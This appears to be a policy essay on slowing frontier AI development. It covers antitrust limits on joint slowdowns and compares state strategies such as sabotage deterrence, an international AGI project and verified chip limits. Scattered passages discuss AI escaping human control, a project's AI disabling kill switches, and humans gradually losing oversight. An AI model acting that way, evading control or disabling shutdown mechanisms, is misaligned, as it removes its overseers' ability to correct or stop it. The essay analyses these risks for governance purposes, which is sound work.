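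Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the outline as "regulatory capture".

### What a waiting period would change

The length of the wait matters a great deal. If Ash, one of the three companies in the invented industry, needs eight months to build its next model, and each model halves the time it takes to build another, five generations take 15.5 months. Adding a three-month wait after each of the first four, with no progress during the waits, brings the total to 27.5 months. The wait hardly matters at the start, when building a model takes most of a year, but by the end it lengthens the fifth generation from two weeks to three and a half months.

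A long enough wait would also keep Ash from getting far ahead of its rivals. If Birch follows the same path three months behind and neither has to wait, Birch has finished only its second generation when Ash finishes its fifth. A 14-day wait doesn't narrow that gap. With a three-month wait, Birch has finished its fourth by then, so Ash is one generation ahead instead of three. The same rule would therefore give safety researchers more time and make it harder for a small lead to become a decisive advantage.

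Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose. That fits Gan's model of AI races, in which a lab will accept a far longer delay if its rivals must too. It also fits the suspicion that companies ask for rules they don't expect to get. Anthropic could weaken that suspicion by promising to lengthen its wait as soon as a named rival did the same.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

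If Ash, Birch and Cedar agreed among themselves to wait three months, they might break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, particularly those to fix prices, share out customers or limit output, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by deciding whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. Offenders can face criminal charges, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

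A joint slowdown looks like a limit on output. Say the three companies each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to one another. If they agree to halve that, each saves $5 billion a year and keeps its customers, who wait longer for better AI. The companies would gain from this deal even if their models were perfectly safe, so an official can't tell from the slowdown alone whether they agreed to it out of fear of the risks or to increase profits.

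In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them in cars. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. An AI slowdown would have the opposite purpose, delaying the dangerous product so that safety measures could catch up. But the carmakers' programme also looked like cooperation for the public good, which gives officials reason to be suspicious of similar agreements between AI developers.

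A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that forbade engineers to compete on price. The engineers had argued that cheap work would be dangerous. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not win by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The argument for slowing down AI development is close to the one the court rejected, since it rests on the claim that competition makes each developer careless.

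The law treats joint research much more leniently. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit their damages in an antitrust suit to the plaintiff's actual losses. Ash and Birch could therefore pool money to study how to detect deception in AI models. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, such as an agreement to slow down.

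Congress extended similar protection in 2004 to organisations that set technical standards, though not to the companies that take part. Companies can also use a standard to shut out a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law. If Ash and Birch wrote a safety standard that only their own training methods could meet, Cedar could bring a similar case.

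### The exemption the companies asked for

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration was accusing the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that request both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

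The two requests are compatible, since a company might want permission to cooperate while it waits for Congress to act. Ferguson still has a point, because a company needs the exemption much less once a law limits the pace of development. Competitors don't make an agreement with one another by obeying the same law, and US courts generally let them lobby together for one.

Antitrust experts who favour cooperation on safety mostly oppose an exemption too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether the law should give special protection to competitors that coordinate a slowdown. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance would help. One contributor pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards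 in the name of safety. Another feared that if officials could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would soon excuse it for other fashionable causes.

The guidance could take the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. As a loose precedent, the department and the Federal Trade Commission announced in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Sharing the results of safety tests is similar, so the department could probably approve it in a letter. A shared limit on the speed of development would do the most to reduce racing, but it would be much harder to approve.

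### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

"Regulatory capture" usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator. Critics of pacing use the term for a company that seeks rules its competitors will struggle to meet. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the criticism that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but also proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) says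 the exemption is simply meant to create a cartel.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading developers depends on whom it slows. In the table, capability rises by one unit a month without limits and by half a unit a month during a slowdown, and every slowdown lasts a year.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at the start | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| After a year with no limit | 24 | 21 | 15 |
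| After a year with everyone at half speed | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| After a year with half speed only above level 12 | 18 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| After a year in which only Ash slows down | 18 | 21 | 15 |

If everyone slows equally, the order and the gaps stay the same. Birch is still three units behind Ash, but at half speed it needs six months to cover that distance instead of three, so Ash's lead in time has doubled. This is the critics' strongest argument, since a leader that wanted to stay ahead would favor such a rule.

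A limit that applies only to the most advanced models has the opposite effect. Birch and Cedar move at full speed until they reach level 12, and all the gaps halve. Amodei has defended California's AI safety law on similar grounds, because it exempts companies below a certain size. If Anthropic supports such a limit while it leads, it offers to give up part of its advantage, so the limit would be a poor way to protect itself from competitors.

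Ash can also slow down alone, but then Birch, which never agreed to be careful, overtakes it after six months and takes the lead.

The critics still have a good argument against a limit on advanced models, which is that it lets challengers gain on the leader but not overtake it. If Birch had found a better method and could advance by 1.5 units a month, it would pass Ash after six months in a free race. Under the limit, it would reach level 12 after two months and then stay one unit behind for as long as the rule lasted. A regulator could avoid this by letting each developer proceed once outside auditors are satisfied with its safety work, however long that takes. Birch could then overtake Ash by satisfying the auditors first. The drawback is that companies would have billions of dollars to gain by persuading auditors to be lenient, a risk that a rule based on fixed dates avoids.

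Rules also cost money to follow, and the burden is heavier for small companies. If an evaluation team and the paperwork cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half for one that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies removes the problem until one of them reaches the frontier. By then it will usually have raised far more than $50 million for computing power, so the cost of compliance is unlikely to keep it out.

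A slowdown might be a good idea even if Anthropic would profit from it. Companies that are behind have an equally strong interest in opposing any rule that would hold them back once they caught up, and Nvidia sells more chips if developers move faster. It is better to judge a proposal by its terms than by who benefits. A proposal made in good faith would leave out prices and customers, exempt developers that are far behind, and give someone other than the companies the power to end it.

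### Four ways to set the pace

The table compares the main designs. Its last two rows are judgements, because nobody has used any of these designs to slow AI development for long enough to measure the effect.

| | Voluntary pledges | Agreement among companies | Standards body | Public rule with outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | Each company | The members | Whoever has the votes | A legislature and a regulator |
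| Who can enter | Anyone | Anyone the members can't keep out | Anyone who can meet the standard | Anyone who can afford to comply |
| Who detects cheating | Auditors the company invites | Other members, or a shared auditor | Testers who certify models | Auditors with a legal right of access |
| Misalignment risk | Slightly lower | Lower while the agreement lasts | Lower if customers insist on the standard | Lowest if the auditors are competent |
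| Power concentration | About the same | Higher | Depends on who votes | Lower among companies, but the government gains power |

The Accord's commitments and Anthropic's 14-day wait are voluntary pledges. Amodei believes that such pledges spread because companies compete for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for embedded evaluators, which barely reduce a company's lead. It is much less likely to work for slowing down, because a recruit's opinion matters less to a company than three months' head start. Amodei also acknowledges that the company in front has the most influence over others' standards, but that its position there speeds up the whole field.

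An agreement among companies could bind them all to the same limit, and they could sign it long before Congress passed a law, but it would also do the most damage to competition. To check that nobody was cheating, Ash and Birch would have to learn about each other's training plans, and companies that discuss how fast to improve their products may find it easy to discuss prices too. Companies might also hesitate to expose a partner whose cooperation they need, which would weaken the protection rivals provide against a leader that wants power. A neutral auditor could solve part of this by reviewing every company's plans and telling the others only whether someone had broken the limit. If Cedar never signed, it could still race ahead, and the members might then abandon the deal or try to cut off Cedar's supply of chips.

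Hassabis has proposed a standards body. Such a body could decide what tests a model must pass before its developer trains a stronger one, and the law already provides for such work. One of the Chamber's contributors thought that a standards organisation might deal with safety concerns without any change to antitrust law. The steel-pipe case shows why the membership rules matter. If votes depend on paying dues or sending delegates, the richest developers will control the body. Giving most of the votes to independent scientists and the developers' customers would make that harder. A standard also slows only the developers that choose to follow it, unless insurers, large customers or a government demand certification. Tests before release would miss the most dangerous period, since a company can use a model for its own research months before selling it.

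A public rule binds every developer in the country, including any that would never have signed a voluntary agreement, and it is the only one of the four designs that can punish a developer for refusing to let auditors in. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank, whereas no comparable penalties back an evaluator whom Anthropic has invited. Karpf is right about enforcement, but invited evaluators may still be useful. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms can sustain a slowdown only if each would soon notice that another had sped up, and an evaluator who works inside the company every day would notice sooner than anyone outside.

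The danger of a public rule is misuse. A president who could block training runs might block those of a company that had refused to help with surveillance. Legislators could reduce this danger by writing the criteria into the law, letting developers appeal quickly to a court, and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons. They could also make the speed limit expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. But such safeguards take time, and AI changes quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A law that named today's models or amounts of computing power could be useless within a year, so it would have to give the regulator some discretion, which would make misuse easier.

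A public rule that limits only the most advanced models looks best for reducing both concentrated power and misalignment risk, provided courts can restrain the regulator. Someone who distrusts the government more than the companies could reasonably prefer a standards body with independent members, and accept that it would slow development less. An agreement among the companies alone is the hardest to defend, because they would write the limit, police it and profit from it. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a year or two, before a legislature could act, might still find such an agreement better than nothing.

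None of these designs would bind a Chinese developer, and a US law faces obstacles at home. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Parekh. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of the new Congress want strict AI rules, but a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light ones. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

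In the meantime, the companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter on a narrow plan. For example, they could propose a shared three-month wait that applies only to models above a published capability level and ends after a year, with an outside auditor checking compliance. If the department objected to the plan, the companies would at least learn which part was the problem, and Congress would know what a law needed to permit.

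## Which strategies between states keep a balance of power without a race?

A US law could hold American companies to the same pace, but companies in China would not have to obey it, and there is no world government to set a limit for both countries. The two governments can try to stay ahead of each other, threaten to sabotage each other's projects, build AI together, or agree on limits and inspect each other. As with companies, the choice affects the risks of misalignment, misuse and concentrated power. It also affects the chance of war between nuclear powers.

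### Staying ahead

Amodei thinks a race is most dangerous when it is close. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, it would make sense for both to keep pushing the technology, and hardly anything would stop them. Anthropic also gives a political reason for wanting democracies to lead. In one of its scenarios for 2028, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. But according to The Decoder, Amodei wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and his main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button".

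The main tool for keeping a lead is control over chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

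Suppose a Chinese developer is three months behind the American leader and chip controls halve its speed. A year later it has made six months' worth of progress and is nine months behind. If the leader then stopped, the Chinese developer would need another eighteen months to catch up. The leader could use that time for safety work, but chip controls don't require it to. If Ash and Birch are both American and level with each other, neither can use a nine-month lead over China to slow down, because each still fears the other. Chip controls therefore reduce misalignment risk mainly when a shared domestic rule requires the leaders to use their lead to proceed more cautiously.

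The controls probably also give defenders more time to prepare for Chinese open-weight models. But like earlier export controls, they make a rival less able to resist American domination.

Rendall and colleagues argue against trying to win the race. They mainly criticize Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who recommended in 2024 that the United States compete fiercely, "cash in" part of its lead for alignment work if necessary, and negotiate a global safety regime from a position of strength. They point out that this plan requires China not to attack before the United States finishes, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a war whose toll Americans will bear. It also requires Washington to still care about safety once it is winning, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

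They also describe several ways a race could lead to war. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so both sides may enter a crisis believing they would win. A cyberattack may already have crippled one of them without its knowledge. If a government feared that its rival's AI could soon find its submarines or build a perfect missile defence, it might fire its weapons while they still worked. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even superintelligence at these tasks, but a government that was wrongly afraid could still start a war. An AI race would also worsen the dispute over Taiwan because of the chip factories there.

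These arguments apply better to speeding up one's own AI development than to slowing a rival down, because a chip control doesn't by itself shorten anyone's safety tests. But the Chinese government can't easily tell whether the United States wants time for caution or wants to win, and a country that expects to lose permanently has the strongest reason to gamble. Rendall and colleagues treat the repeated loosening of American chip controls, including conditional permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, as evidence that the United States was not consistently racing. By the same reasoning, the November rule looks like a step towards a race.

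### Threatening sabotage

A government that can't catch up in AI could try to stop the leading country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from any bid for dominance through AI by threatening to disable the project behind it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

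States have sabotaged weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea. None of the targeted countries could retaliate with a nuclear arsenal like China's or America's.

If the threat of attack works, both states slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as an advantage over racing, in which each side tries to slow only its opponent. The threat also keeps the two states roughly equal, since neither can get far ahead without risking an attack.

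Deterrence by sabotage depends on the chance that a rival notices the project in time, dares to act, and succeeds. The probabilities of these three steps multiply. Suppose a government would gain as much from a successful bid for dominance as it would lose from a failed one. It will hold back only if the chance of failure is above 50%. If each step is 80% likely, the rival has a 51% chance of stopping the project, and deterrence barely holds. If better security cuts the success rate of sabotage to 60%, that chance falls to 38%, and the government goes ahead.

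An intelligence explosion is harder to detect than a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a related plan, points out that radar stations can detect a nuclear launch, and that each side knows the other can detect it. An intelligence explosion has no such signal. A government might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree about whether one has begun, and it could bomb a harmless project or wait too long. The threat of sabotage makes detection even harder, because it gives developers a strong reason to hide their work.

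Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states will be able to deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over activity that looks harmless, but think one might take the risk if the other's AI were obviously improving itself very fast. The threat is therefore least believable early on, when there is most time to stop the project, and most likely to cause a war near the end.

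Sabotage also does little to protect people from their own government, which needs less of an advantage over them than over a nuclear rival.

### One project with several owners

If countries built AGI together, they would not need to race one another, and the partners might stop the strongest of them from ruling the rest. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed version modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and a private American company, COMSAT, managed it for the first 15 years.

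The AGI project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would pay for the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. They would also agree not to train models outside the project using more than a set amount of computing power (initially 10^27 operations), unless the project approved and could check what they were doing.

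Members would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and all countries in good standing 10%. Other members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AGI, when to deploy a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders would together hold 67%, just enough, so the United States would need the support of every other founder or some votes from outside the founding group.

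That protection could fail because companies may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or about 68%, and could make major decisions alone too. MacAskill's summary prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which means six governments, but the draft treaty at the end of the same proposal omits this condition. Anyone using the draft would need to restore it, because the check on American power may depend on it.

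The project would offer benefits to outside countries that did not train very large models without permission or attack a member. These countries would get part of the profits, access to some of the project's AI, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the conditions would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes the benefits would discourage racing, theft and corner-cutting.

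For security, the project would put half its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. It would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders. A method called secret sharing can split a key into nine pieces so that any six recover it and any five reveal nothing, so five governments could not run a model from their stored pieces. They might still steal it from a data centre, because a computer has to hold usable weights while it runs the model.

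A successful project would have no outside rival, so its safety would depend on internal checks. MacAskill expects a coalition to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy, because each government fears the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. The partners also control things the project needs. The Netherlands, for example, could stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips.

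Both kinds of leverage could weaken when they are most needed. The Dutch threat matters less once AGI can design and build chipmaking machines. A kill switch is useless if the project's AI or the army guarding the building has disabled it. MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse shared switches, and mentions a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. A founder with 2% of the chips could destroy 2% of the computing power, which would do little to stop a coup.

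The other difficulty is that China might not join a monopoly that the United States largely controls, even though being allowed to buy the best chips is a real attraction. If it refused, the project would in effect be a coalition lead, with the same danger of provoking a race or a war. If it joined, members would have time to slow down, which would lower misalignment risk, and fewer organisations would hold the strongest models, which would lower misuse risk.

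MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible plan, but he worries that it could be bureaucratic, make bad decisions, and concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. If they are, creating a monopoly would remove the protection that rivals provide, for little benefit.

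### Separate projects under shared limits

The United States and China could instead keep their own AI companies and agree on how far those companies may advance the technology. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends such a deal, which it calls Plan A, and describes it year by year. In this scenario, which is not a forecast, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

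Under one plan, two countries keep a balance of power without a race by setting a ceiling on AI capability and raising it for both at the same time. Companies still compete below the ceiling, but they publish their research so others can catch up. In the mid-2030s the countries stop at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises the reasoning from an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. Nearly every kind of power would be more widely spread than in a race, because several companies in several countries would have equally good AI.

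Neither country would trust the other to obey. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how they would check. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to an approved data centre. They could find the old chips through sales records and because existing data centres are so large. The scenario's estimate is that this would locate 98.5% of the old chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

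*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, given serious effort, states could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years by installing special hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that measuring only totals, such as the computing power used to train a model, would not be enough, because inspectors could not tell a medical model from one that designs weapons.

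A deal can fail even if the inspections work. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that chips would keep piling up while the countries held back. On Forethought's reading of the plan, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

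How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If AI was almost certain to escape human control anyway, a faster explosion adds little danger. But if the risk was 10% and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion altogether, the deal could cause the event it was meant to prevent.

Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new computing power. The United States would build data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission to continue. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its data centres without attacking its homeland.

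Forethought's strongest objection is that the victim of cheating might not retaliate. Fear of retaliation prevents a first strike in nuclear deterrence, but here it could deter the victim from punishing the cheater. Suppose China catches the United States cheating in 2040, when China has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States has 35%. If China destroys the American data centres, the United States destroys China's, and both fall back on chips they stored before the deal, which leaves China with 8% and the United States with 80%. China would go from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it and would ruin its own economy as well, so it might prefer to race.

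Forethought would rather freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. This has drawbacks, because secret projects can obtain leaked software more easily than they can obtain factories, and researchers may find larger models that reason in readable text easier to control than smaller ones that don't. But countries that start with a freeze can build more chips later, whereas they will be reluctant to destroy chips they have already built. That is a good reason to begin with the freeze, even for someone who is unsure which approach is safer.

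*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. A government may hesitate to put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would improve on the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

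The same critique warns of surveillance, because inspectors could read much of what people ask AI to do at a time when most work passes through it. Under the plan, some computers would keep no records, but by the critique's account it limits full protection to the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It allows a million times as many with no such protection. The plan would also ban more advanced open-weight models, which would reduce misuse but leave people no private alternative. The author who replied said the plan would still work without that ban and with far more private use. A treaty could include both changes from the start, though it would then have to rely more on other defences against misuse.

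Monitoring might spread too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan but accepts that if consumer chip production roughly doubled, governments might have to ration the chips or redesign them so that nobody could train AI on them.

### Comparing the four

The entries below are judgements. No state has tried the last three strategies on AI, and nobody has measured the effects of the first.

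| | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration of power | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition lead | Lower only if the leaders spend the lead on safety | Somewhat lower, because rivals' models come later | Higher between states | Higher if the rival expects to lose for good |
| Threatened sabotage | Lower while the threat works | About the same | Lower between states, about the same within them | Highest |
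| International project | Lower if it keeps its monopoly | Lower | Higher unless the partners can restrain the leader | Lower if China joins |
| Verified shared limits | Lower while they last, perhaps higher if they fail late | Lower if they cover open weights | Lower between states and companies, with more government surveillance | Lower while they last |

Verified limits come closest to a balance of power without a race, but they are hard to obtain. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's proposers see a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. They also report that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

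A lead can both raise and lower the chance of a deal. The country that is falling behind usually has more reason to want one, according to one author's reply to the critique. Chip controls may therefore make China more eager to sign and the United States less eager. An American government that wants a treaty would do best to offer one while it is ahead and treat the controls as something it can trade. If it waits until China has caught up, it will want the deal more but have less to offer.

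States can take some steps without a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress and would slow if American progress did. If so, the fear that China would race ahead of a cautious America is exaggerated, although the closer China gets to the frontier, the less it depends on American progress. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment with rivals, since no state gains when another loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research lowers misalignment risk without weakening any state, as long as the research doesn't also make AI more capable.

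### Would humans stay in charge?

Even if one of these strategies works and several states hold AI of similar strength for decades without a war, people might still slowly lose control. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because employers and governments would no longer need people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to economies, states and culture, and adds that losses in one area can speed up losses in another, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.

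Competition between states could push governments to stop requiring human approval for AI decisions. If AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a speed Kokotajlo considers possible, an official who takes a day to approve a decision delays the AI by the equivalent of 100 days of human thinking. A government that removes the official gains an advantage, and its rivals must then either remove theirs or fall behind. Small differences in growth would also compound quickly. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be nine times larger after a decade. A country that grew more slowly because its people insisted on understanding each decision could become too weak to maintain the balance of power, even if no one attacked it.

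The pressure is greatest in defence. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

Critics of the theory answer that people with well-aligned AI would not gradually become powerless, because they could ask the AI where events were heading and use its advice to change course. This reply is stronger if the danger comes from ignorance than if it comes from competition. An AI adviser could correctly tell a minister why removing human review is bad for everyone, and also that keeping it will mean losing to a rival. In that case, aligned AI would help only if it also made agreements between rivals easier to reach and verify.

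The agreement would also have to protect ordinary people's interests. A reader of the critique of Plan A thought that whoever holds power under any such plan would benefit from keeping the limits on AI and dropping the protections for everyone else. The United States and China could balance each other and still agree that neither needs to listen to its citizens. Voters can make this harder while governments still depend on them, which is a reason to put the protections into law early.

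Even the plans for avoiding a race hand some decisions to AI. Forethought suggests that very reliable AI systems could bomb a cheating state's data centres without human approval, because a government might hesitate to act. In Plan A, AI takes control of the nuclear missiles around 2040, once alignment is judged to be solved, so that no leader can launch them on a whim. People continue to decide ordinary policy. A deliberate handover has an important advantage over a gradual one, since people can set conditions first, but it is very hard to reverse if they were wrong about alignment.

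Rivals could agree to slow the drift instead. Plan A limits each country's economy to doubling once a year, so countries lose less by keeping people involved. A treaty could also require a person to approve certain decisions, especially launching nuclear weapons, and several states have already given such assurances. Inspectors could check that these decisions require a person's approval, but they would find it hard to check whether that person ever rejects the AI's recommendation.
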